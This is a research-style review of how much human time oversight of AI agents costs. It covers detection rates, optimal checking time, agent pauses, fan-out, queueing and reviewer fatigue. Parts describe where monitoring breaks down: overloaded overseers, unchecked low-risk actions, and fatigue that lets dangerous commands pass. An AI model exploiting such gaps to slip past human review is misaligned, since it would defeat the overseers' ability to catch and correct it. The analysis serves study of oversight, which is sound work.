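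Conversely, people with equal scores can have different habits. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that when AI recommends an answer, it changes how much evidence people require, whereas when it helps them weigh possible hypotheses, their threshold stays close to what it would be without AI.

The best threshold for rejecting an output depends on how common faults are. Under Peh and colleagues' formula, a reviewer who expects half of the outputs to be faulty should reject an output if the evidence favours a fault at all, but if only one in 100 is faulty, the evidence has to favour a fault by 99 to 1. These figures assume that all right decisions are equally valuable and all mistakes equally bad. Half of the outputs in the trace-review study were wrong, so its participants had good reason to be more suspicious than people reviewing a reliable agent.

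Small samples make *d*′ unstable. In that study, the two displays had the same detection rate and differed by only two false alarms. Yet *d*′ was 1.38 for the old display and 2.15 for the new, after a standard correction that avoids infinite values when a rate is 0 or 100%.

### How many reviews a study needs

For a comparison of two average times, the usual formula for the number of reviews in each condition is

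*n* ≈ 15.7 × *σ*²/Δ²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the times and Δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Across all answers in the trace-review study, the standard deviation of review time was about 76 seconds, and the new display saved about 12 seconds. Detecting a saving that small would take 15.7 × 76²/12², or about 630 independent reviews per display, and the study had 48. When people found an error, the display saved 41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62, so about 36 reviews per display would be enough.

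The smaller number counts only reviews in which someone finds an error. That happened in 13 of 48 reviews with each display, so getting 36 such reviews would take about 133 reviews. People may also find different errors with each display, in which case the two sets of times wouldn't be comparable.

Reviews by the same person aren't independent. If each person used one display for four reviews, and any two of that person's review times had a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 1,200 reviews instead of 630. It might need fewer if everyone used both displays, because differences in people's usual speed would largely cancel out of the comparison.

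Measuring a change in detection also requires a large sample. Showing that a display raises the detection rate from 54% to 64% would take about 376 faulty outputs per display. A study large enough to show that people work faster can therefore be too small to show whether they miss more faults.

### Testing comprehension directly

Researchers who study pilots, drivers and medical staff have tried to measure what people understand while they work. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher pauses a simulation at unpredictable moments and asks the participant what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A researcher might ask someone overseeing a coding agent on the Billing task which files the agent has changed, how the code treats a refund and what the agent will do next.

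*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, which pauses a task to ask the person questions about it. SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. A method that asks questions without pausing the task did so in 64% of studies. But evidence on SAGAT's reliability is limited. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

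Pausing a task to ask the overseer questions makes it take longer. In a pilot study of trauma training, *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, 17 questions over three pauses lengthened an 8-minute scenario to 14 minutes. Software is easier to pause than an operating theatre, but a question about refunds, for example, could lead the overseer to a fault they would otherwise have missed. Asking the questions after the overseer has given a verdict avoids this.

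Peh and colleagues use this approach in their test. After candidates submit their work, the AI is switched off and they answer questions about what the work says or does. An accurate description counts as right even if the work is wrong, so the test distinguishes candidates who submitted faulty work from those who didn't know what they had submitted. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

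*AgentGUI* (2026) also timed how long eight people took to answer questions about agents' traces, using a new display and an existing one. With the new display, they were 59 seconds faster on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds faster on questions about the files it had produced. This shows they could look up facts faster, but not that they would be better at judging whether the work was right.

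Asking people to predict the agent's next action has a similar limit, since a correct prediction may show only that the person can follow the agent's plan. The researcher would also have to hide any reasoning text that reveals the action.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes an oral examination of up to 90 minutes for larger projects, arranged at short notice. The people responsible explain the work without using AI to produce their answers. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 randomly chosen projects would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The meetings would take up to 25.5 hours in total, plus preparation. No developer has yet piloted the idea.

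Eye tracking is less intrusive but shows only where people look. When Dissanayake and colleagues pooled everyone's data, successful attempts had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute than unsuccessful ones. But among the 16 people who fixed one fault and missed another, the successful attempts had more, so differences between people had reversed the pooled result.

Workload questionnaires measure how demanding a task feels. They can show whether a display tires people out, but a reviewer may rate a task as easy because they overlooked a difficulty. According to Moens and colleagues, people's ratings of their own awareness also tend to reflect workload and confidence, and usually don't match the results of direct questions.

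### A protocol and its cost

A trial could combine these methods to estimate how many minutes reviewers need for one kind of work, such as short code changes. The researchers would collect 60 real outputs from a current agent, 20 of them faulty. Two experts would judge each output independently, and a third would settle disagreements. This would take about three hours of expert time per output.

Each of 120 reviewers would then judge 12 outputs in random order, three under each time limit of 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes. A third of the outputs would be faulty, but reviewers wouldn't know what proportion was. The clock would start when the output appeared and stop at the verdict, and the software would record interruptions separately. Reviewers would also judge two outputs with no time limit, to show how long they choose to take. After four of the reviews, chosen at random, they would answer questions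 about the work with the screen hidden.

A session would last about two and a half hours: 90 minutes of timed reviews and 20 minutes each for practice, the untimed reviews and the questions. Together, the sessions would yield about 120 reviews of faulty outputs at each limit, enough to estimate the detection rate for these particular faults to within about nine percentage points. Estimates for new faults would be less certain. If detection rates vary between faults with a standard deviation of 25 points, a sample of 20 faults leaves an uncertainty of about 11 points either way, however many people review them.

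A second group of 120 people could test the effect of rarer faults. Each person would review 12 outputs at the eight-minute limit, only one of them faulty. Comparing this group's detection rate with the first group's at eight minutes could reveal a drop of about 18 percentage points or more.

| Part of the trial | Paid hours | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judge 60 outputs | 180 | $27,000 |
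| Main group of 120 reviewers | 300 | $45,000 |
| Group with rare faults | 300 | $45,000 |
| Total | 780 | $117,000 |

METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first trial. The total leaves out the cost of the researchers' time and the software. Without the second group, the trial would cost $72,000 but would not show how people perform when faults are rare.

Permission prompts would be quicker to study because each takes only seconds. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* describes a method that researchers could adapt. The time limit shortens after a block of 16 trials if a person gets at least 15 right, and lengthens otherwise. The final limit shows how much time that person needs to stay accurate. At 20 seconds per prompt, each block would take about five minutes. Each block would need several safe and several dangerous requests, because someone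 who approved everything would still get 15 right if only one request were dangerous.

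## How much checking is worth its time

A detection curve shows what share of faults people catch in a given number of minutes, but not how many minutes are worth spending. Each extra minute of checking catches fewer faults than the one before, and eventually further checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo calculates that point for AI drafts, using a model originally developed to plan searches at sea.

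### Checking as a search

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed search theory for the US Navy in the 1940s. Koopman (1957) set out the part that Lijo uses, which covers how to divide a limited amount of searching among the places where a target might be. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) applies the same theory to finding survivors. Checking a draft is the simplest case, because there is only one place to search, so the only decision is how long to look.

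Suppose a reviewer looks steadily through a draft with no idea where a fault might be. If there is one, they are as likely to come across it in the next minute as in any other, so the chance that they still haven't found it shrinks by the same proportion every minute. The chance that they have found it after *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If *κ* is 5 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of faults in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. This is the detection curve from the previous section without its initial delay or its ceiling.

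### When to stop

Let *q* be the chance that a draft is faulty, *R* the minutes needed to repair a fault the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs later, often to somebody else. The expected total, including those later costs, is

*V* + *q*(1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*))*R* + *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*)*c*.

One more minute of checking costs a minute. It uncovers a fault with a probability of about *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*)/*κ*, and each fault found saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should therefore continue for as long as

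*q*e^(−*V*/*κ*)(*c* − *R*)/*κ* > 1.

At the start *V* is zero, so even the first minute is worthwhile only if *q* is above a threshold,

*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

Above the threshold, the best time to stop is when the expected gain from another minute has fallen to exactly one minute, which happens at

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†).

In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error takes up 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

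| Drafts that are faulty | Best checking time | Faulty drafts that escape, per 1,000 | Expected total per draft | Total with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 | 22.8 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 8.5 | 14.4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 5 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

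At a 10% error rate, 12 minutes of checking saves more than 40 minutes overall. At 1%, the best check takes 50 seconds and saves about four seconds overall, so a reviewer loses almost nothing by skipping it.

### Better models and easier checks

The number of escaped errors is the same in the first four rows, although the highest model error rate is twenty times the lowest. A reviewer who follows the rule stops checking when the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%, which happens sooner with a better model. A company that switched from a model with a 10% error rate to one with a 1% error rate would save 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but send out just as many faulty drafts. Escaped errors start to fall only when the model's error rate is below 0.85%, and at that point the drafts are no longer worth checking.

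The time saved by an improvement in accuracy depends on the ratio between the old and new error rates. When the stakes are high enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%, because both cut the error rate tenfold.

Making faults easier to find can improve both speed and quality. If page references or better tests halved *κ* to 2.5 minutes, the best check at a 10% error rate would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and about 4 faulty drafts per 1,000 would escape instead of 8.5. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that an answer has to be easy to verify, and it fits the results of the maze experiments. At a 1% error rate, however, the same change would lengthen the best check from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a search that was barely worth starting would become worthwhile.

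### What over-trust costs

Suppose a reviewer believes that 1% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is 10%. They check each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes and, because they find fewer faults to repair, finish about 12 minutes sooner. But 85 in every 1,000 drafts go out with a fault. Once the time lost to those errors is included, the reviewer's underestimate adds 33.5 minutes per draft.

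In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but still does some checking, loses

*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per draft. The same formula covers a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are, with *m* = 0.1. They waste time on long checks but also catch more faults, and lose only 7 minutes per draft. Someone who doesn't know a model's error rate should therefore guess high.

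The threshold and the best checking time depend on *c*, which an organisation may not know. Lijo suggests calculating a break-even cost instead, by dividing the time AI saves per task by the increase in the share of faulty results. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which business consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4, now a very old model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. AI therefore saved 11.5 minutes per person and added 24.5 errors per 100 people, which gives a break-even cost of 11.5/0.245, or 47 minutes. AI saved time on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

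The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but they may also have seen little reason to check its answers because a wrong answer in the experiment harmed nobody. As Lijo says, we can't tell from the published data how much each explanation applies.

A reviewer may also check too little because errors mostly take up other people's time. If an escaped error takes 600 minutes of the organisation's time but only 60 of the reviewer's, the reviewer's own threshold for checking is 5/50, or 10%, so from their point of view it is sensible not to check a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict between a worker's interests and an institution's standards. In its model, arbitrarily small differences in people's ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour, and some workers delegate too much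 and check too little without being biased or misinformed.

### How many clean audits before checking can stop

A reviewer can stop checking when the error rate is below the threshold, but they first have to find out what it is. If a share *q* of drafts are faulty, the chance that *n* audited drafts in a row are all sound is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than *q*†, the reviewer needs enough clean audits to make this chance 5% or less at *q* = *q*†, which gives

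*n* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*†) ≈ 3/*q*†.

In the example, that is 352 audits of the same kind of task with no faults. At 20 minutes each, they would take 117 hours, although a team that already reviews every draft thoroughly can count those reviews. If the audits caught only 90% of faults, the number of audits needed would rise to about 390.

The test is also hard for a good model to pass. A model with half the threshold error rate would have only a 22% chance of producing 352 sound drafts in a row. A team that found one fault could continue, but would need about 560 audits in total with no second fault. The evidence covers only the audited model, so the team may have to start again after an update.

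### What changes with the assumptions

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one fault that matters, that repairs always work and that reviewers never reject sound work. He also assumes that reviewers decide in advance how long to check. If they instead stop at the first fault they find, the share of drafts with an escaped error is no longer constant. It is 0.60% when the model is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better model.

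The formulas for the threshold and the best time also depend on the exponential curve. With a different curve, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses. The result about over-trust holds for any curve. A reviewer who overestimates the model spends the same time or less on checking and lets through as many faults or more.

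Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger provide some evidence about the curve's shape in *Two-component model of security inspection*. They timed 416 airport screeners judging 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. A near-exponential curve fitted most screeners' results well, but it levelled off, since a screener who has looked at every part of an image can still fail to recognise what they are looking at.

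The most surprising result of Lijo's model, that a more accurate AI does not reduce escaped errors, no longer holds when such a ceiling is added. If reviewers can find only 90% of faults however long they look, the other 10% of faults escape, in addition to the errors that usually escape in 0.85% of drafts. Escaped errors then total 1.85% of drafts when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 0.95% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

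Factory inspection involves the same tradeoff between time and errors. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) derives inspection speeds that weigh the cost of one against the cost of the other. But people don't reliably follow the best policy. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people were compared with an optimal model. They adjusted their decisions to the probability and cost of faults, but often fell back on simple rules, such as always stopping after one look through the item.

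### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked one-page briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up one figure at a time. Some briefs contained a planted error. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

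When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either every figure or none. At a 2% error rate, it made no lookups in about three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% and above it always made all nine. The model of checking predicts a gradual increase instead. Partial checks would have helped a little, since a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors. At a 5% error rate, one lookup would have been better than either a full check or no check by about four minutes per brief.

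In another comparison, 30% of the briefs were faulty, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% were. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, none did. Based on the stated times for checks and errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the record as unverified barely helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

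The experiment confirms that over-trust makes this reviewer faster but worse. However, its instructions stated how serious an error would be. A human reviewer rarely knows that, and may also get bored or feel responsible for the result.

### When an agent should pause

Lijo's model covers one finished draft. An agent that takes many steps could also pause partway through for a check, so that a mistake doesn't spoil everything after it. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking hotels and editing images. Seven disliked being able to confirm the work only at the end.

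The participants usually followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step and waited while it redid everything from there.

Zhou and colleagues gave a formula for the expected time this cycle takes. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p* and pauses after *n* steps. The first error is at step *m* with probability *p*^(*m*−1)(1 − *p*). The person then inspects *m* steps, and the agent redoes *n* − *m* + 1. An agent that goes wrong at step 2 has three steps to redo if it pauses after step 4, and fifteen if it pauses after step 16. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the pauses that minimise the total expected time.

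The table applies this model to settings from Zhou and colleagues' simulation of image editing. The task has 16 steps, each with a 91% chance of being right. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step 3 seconds and redoing one step 10 seconds. The table leaves out the agent's first run and the time spent writing corrections, which don't depend on the schedule.

| Agent pauses | Person confirms and diagnoses | Agent redoes steps | Total (rounded separately) |
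|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 181 seconds | 16 seconds | 196 seconds |
| Every 2 steps | 103 seconds | 24 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Every 4 steps | 67 seconds | 40 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Every 8 steps | 53 seconds | 71 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Only at the end | 53 seconds | 135 seconds | 187 seconds |

Pausing every four steps gives the shortest total, which is the relevant measure if the person has to wait while the agent redoes its work. If the person can do something else during that time, only the first column is oversight time, and the two schedules with the fewest pauses are best.

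Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university, using a simulated agent that made planted errors while shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's pauses and once with a single check at the end. The pauses cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

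Pauses cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The comparison used only tasks with an error. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of real runs would have no error, and pauses could only slow those down.

Most of the time saved was time the agent spent working. Across both conditions, the agent's work took 78% of the total time, confirming took 13%, and diagnosing took 9%. The pauses cut diagnosis time by 17%, or about four seconds per task, but increased the total time people spent confirming. People therefore saved at most a few seconds of attention per task, and may have spent more than they would have without the pauses. But each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to consider, and participants said errors were less confusing to track down.

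More reliable agents need fewer pauses. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule stopped the agent after nearly every step when each step was at most 70% reliable, and only at the end when each was 99% reliable. Longer tasks need more pauses, even at 99% reliability. With the same timings, a 100-step task would need about 11 minutes of checking and redoing if the agent stopped only at the end, but about 3 minutes if it stopped every ten steps.

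The schedule minimises time assuming people notice every error when the agent pauses. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and for the main experiment the researchers reported times but no detection rate. The model also assumes the agent can redo any action it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a pause before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

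## How oversight time grows with faster and more numerous agents

Zhou and colleagues scheduled pauses for one person overseeing one agent, but many people now run several agents at once. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. Robotics researchers have studied a similar situation for more than twenty years and have a simple formula for how many robots one person can keep working. Applied to AI agents, the formula implies that a person can run fewer agents as the agents get faster.

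### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. A person gives it a compass direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the human time it needs each time someone attends to it. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep running at once, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it as

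fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The fraction is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first runs alone, and the "plus one" is the first robot.

Suppose a coding agent can work usefully for 10 minutes and then needs a 2-minute check. One person can run six of these agents (10/2 + 1). A version that works twice as fast would need its check after 5 minutes, but the check would still take 2 minutes because the agent would have done the same amount of work.

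| Agent's speed | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Work passed per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | 5 hours |
| Double | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.5 | 5 hours |
| Ten times | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1.5 | 5 hours |

The last column counts work in hours at the agent's original speed. It stays the same because the person can do at most 30 checks an hour, and each check covers what the original agent did in 10 minutes. With faster agents, a company needs fewer of them per person, but each person passes no more work than before. To double the figure to 10 hours, each check would have to cover twice as much work or take half as long. Either change is an improvement only if the person still catches the same share of faults.

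A faster agent does shorten the wait for a particular job. A job of ten such stretches takes 120 minutes at the original speed, 70 at double speed and 30 at ten times the speed. But 20 of those last 30 minutes are human checking, which a faster agent can't shorten.

Olsen and Goodrich noticed that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The person can then run more robots, but each one does less. A high number of agents per person therefore doesn't by itself show that oversight is efficient.

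One way to measure fan-out is to give a person more robots than they can use and count, at intervals, how many are performing acceptably. Anthropic's similar figure of six agent hours for every employee hour includes all running agents, whether or not their work is acceptable.

### Queues and unnoticed problems

The formula gives an upper limit. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists its assumptions: vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately, and the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention and always attends to the right one.

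In practice, agents sometimes need checking at the same time. Suppose the running and checking times in the example vary randomly around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes, following exponential distributions. By standard queueing theory, each of the six agents would wait an average of 2.8 minutes before each check. The person would be idle 19% of the time, because sometimes no agent needs checking. The work passed per human hour would fall from 5 hours to about 4.

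Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. If each agent in the example waited 3 minutes, fan-out would fall from six to three (10/5 + 1).

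Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed a planned route, and the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. On average, drones waited 35.0 seconds in the queue, 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, and 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem.

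Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The reduction was smallest, at 36%, with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended ways to relieve busy periods, but its operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Dashboards for AI agents could distract people in the same way.

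The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was inactive. Some of those operators may have been thinking, just as a developer who isn't typing may be reading code.

A queue delays the agents, but the person is working the whole time. When a problem goes unnoticed, the person's time may be wasted too, and a better alert could save some of it. Waiting is also more dangerous when the agent keeps acting. A coding agent that stops and waits loses only time, but a drone keeps flying, possibly into a threat. Agents that keep acting after they have gone wrong pose a similar risk.

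Keeping a person fully occupied may also hurt their performance. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the version of the example with random timing, four agents would keep the person busy 60% of the time, five agents 72% and six agents 81%, so a 70% threshold would lower the limit from six agents to four.

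In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed experiments with other vehicles. They found that one person could control up to twelve highly autonomous missiles, but only about five combat drones on a demanding mission. They doubted that the numbers were comparable, because the studies differed in how much the vehicles did alone and in what counted as control.

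### Trust and agents that depend on each other

Neglect time depends partly on the person. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner than they need to. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could run. The number people actually ran fell further below the limit as the gap between their estimate and the robot's ability grew.

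If the overseer in the example didn't trust the agents and checked each one every 4 minutes, the original formula would give a fan-out of three, even though the agents could safely run for 10 minutes. An overseer who trusted them enough to leave each one alone for 30 minutes could run 16, but each agent might spend 20 of those minutes building on a mistake.

When a person runs agents of different kinds, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Suppose someone adds a research agent that runs for an hour and then needs a 15-minute review. During that review, a coding agent with a neglect time of 10 minutes will have to wait, even if the person has plenty of free time over the day.

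The formula also assumes that the robots' tasks are independent. Crandall and colleagues measured how 13 people worked with robots that each had a separate goal to find, and used the results to predict how 24 other people would do with three robots. The predictions were close in simple environments, but in complex ones, people with the simpler robots finished sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so these people posted robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear nearby. Dependence between agents could also slow oversight. If two coding agents edit the same files, for example, the overseer has to check whether their changes conflict.

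### Catching up after looking away

The overseer spends part of each interaction working out what the agent is doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction into choosing a robot, regaining its context, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as instructions. They suggest that regaining context probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are.

Direct measurements of catch-up time are scarce. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to time how long operators took to regain their understanding of a drone's situation, but their software recorded only when an operator selected a drone, not when the operator understood its problem. The 263.7 seconds is how long operators took to notice a problem, so it can't be used to estimate how long they took to catch up.

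Crandall and colleagues tried an indirect measure with 40 people who guided simulated robots through mazes and did arithmetic in between. They timed how long it took, after a person returned to a robot, for its performance to start improving. They warn that the measure is not always accurate, and a robot's performance may keep falling while the person catches up.

During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had only about 15 seconds to veto a computer's decision to fire. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft.

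AI agents may shorten the time available in a similar way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents delegate work to other agents, activity speeds up and less time passes between a failure and its consequences. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists a related possible failure, in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. Neither report measures how quickly people can intervene. Richard and colleagues left the question out because it requires experiments with human operators.

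The time a person spends catching up also affects how often an agent should pause. Suppose that, in the 2-minute check, the person spends 1 minute catching up and 1 minute checking the agent's 10 minutes of work. If the agent paused every 5 minutes, each check would take 1.5 minutes, and the work passed per human hour would fall from 5 hours to 3.3. If it paused every hour, each check would take 7 minutes, and the work passed per human hour would rise to 8.6 hours. Longer runs could never raise this above 10 hours, because checking takes 1 minute for every 10 minutes of work.

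### Reading speed against output speed

Dividing Anthropic's average output per prompt by its median turn length gives roughly 3,200 words a minute for Claude Code, about 13 times as fast as someone reading 250 words a minute.

An overseer who read everything would need 9.6 minutes for each 45-second turn. Fan-out would be 0.75/9.6 + 1, or 1.08, so a single agent would take almost all of the overseer's time. Doubling the agent's speed would lower fan-out only to 1.04. Anthropic estimates that its engineers would need 424 hours to read a week's output, so they probably leave most of it unread.

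Reading even a short report takes longer than a typical turn. At the same reading speed, a 200-word summary takes 48 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 1.9, not counting the time to check the work or write the next request. People can run many agents only if the agents work for much longer between messages. With a 45-minute turn and a 10-minute review, for example, fan-out would be 5.5.

### Whether longer tasks take proportionally longer to review

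Letting agents run for longer saves human time only if review time grows more slowly than the work. The table starts from the same 2-minute check for 10 minutes of work and applies three invented rules. Review time grows with the square root of the work's length under the first rule, and with the length raised to the power of 1.2 under the last.

| Growth of review time | Review of 1 hour's work | Review of 10 hours' work | Work passed per human hour, 10-hour stretches |
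|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the work | 4.9 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 38.7 hours |
| In proportion | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Faster than the work | 17 minutes | 4.5 hours | 2.2 hours |

Oversight time could plausibly grow more slowly when someone can test the result without retracing the agent's steps. An agent might spend ten hours making a program faster and change only a few lines. The overseer could time the program and read those lines in minutes, but would still have to check that the program gives the right answers.

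Oversight time is more likely to grow proportionally if the overseer has to read every change and the agent makes changes at a steady rate. It could grow faster than that when changes affect each other. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The overseer has to work out which pairs interact, even though most won't.

An agent is also more likely to make a mistake in a longer stretch of work. If it has a 5% chance of making a mistake in each 10 minutes, it has a 26% chance of making at least one in an hour, and the overseer then has to search more steps to find the first mistake.

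The evidence doesn't show which rule is closest to the truth. Doing OpenAI's GDPval tasks took an average of 404 minutes and grading them took 109, or 27% as long. This single average doesn't show whether the percentage rises or falls for longer tasks. Sun and colleagues found that AI models miss more of the important decisions in longer records, but the study didn't time human reviewers.

The question is becoming more important because agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold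 growth a year.

If the 27% ratio held at that length, a reviewer would spend 7.3 hours on each attempt. Half of the attempts would fail, so one success would take an average of two attempts and 14.6 hours of review. If each review still took 109 minutes, one success would take only 3.6 hours of review. Uncertainty about how review time grows therefore changes the estimate of human time by a factor of four.

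The time horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

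The tasks agents can complete also seem to be shorter in everyday work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times the length OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's.

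Neither kind of task length measures how long the result takes to check. To measure that, researchers would need to have people review similar work from tasks of different lengths, such as one, four and sixteen hours, and record how many minutes they need to reach the same detection rate. They would also need to record how much the agent produced, because a task that takes a person ten hours might end in a large program or a single number. No one appears to have published such a study.

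### Asking a tiring reviewer about everything

Running more agents also means more permission prompts. Six agents that each ask for approval 20 times an hour would send their overseer 120 prompts an hour. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets worse in this way and compares asking them about every action with asking about only some.

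Turan wrote out 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as needing approval or a block. An automated guard, made up of fixed rules and a small AI model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions at or above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran unchecked. After *ℓ* reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

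*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions after 50 and only a fifth from 65 onwards.

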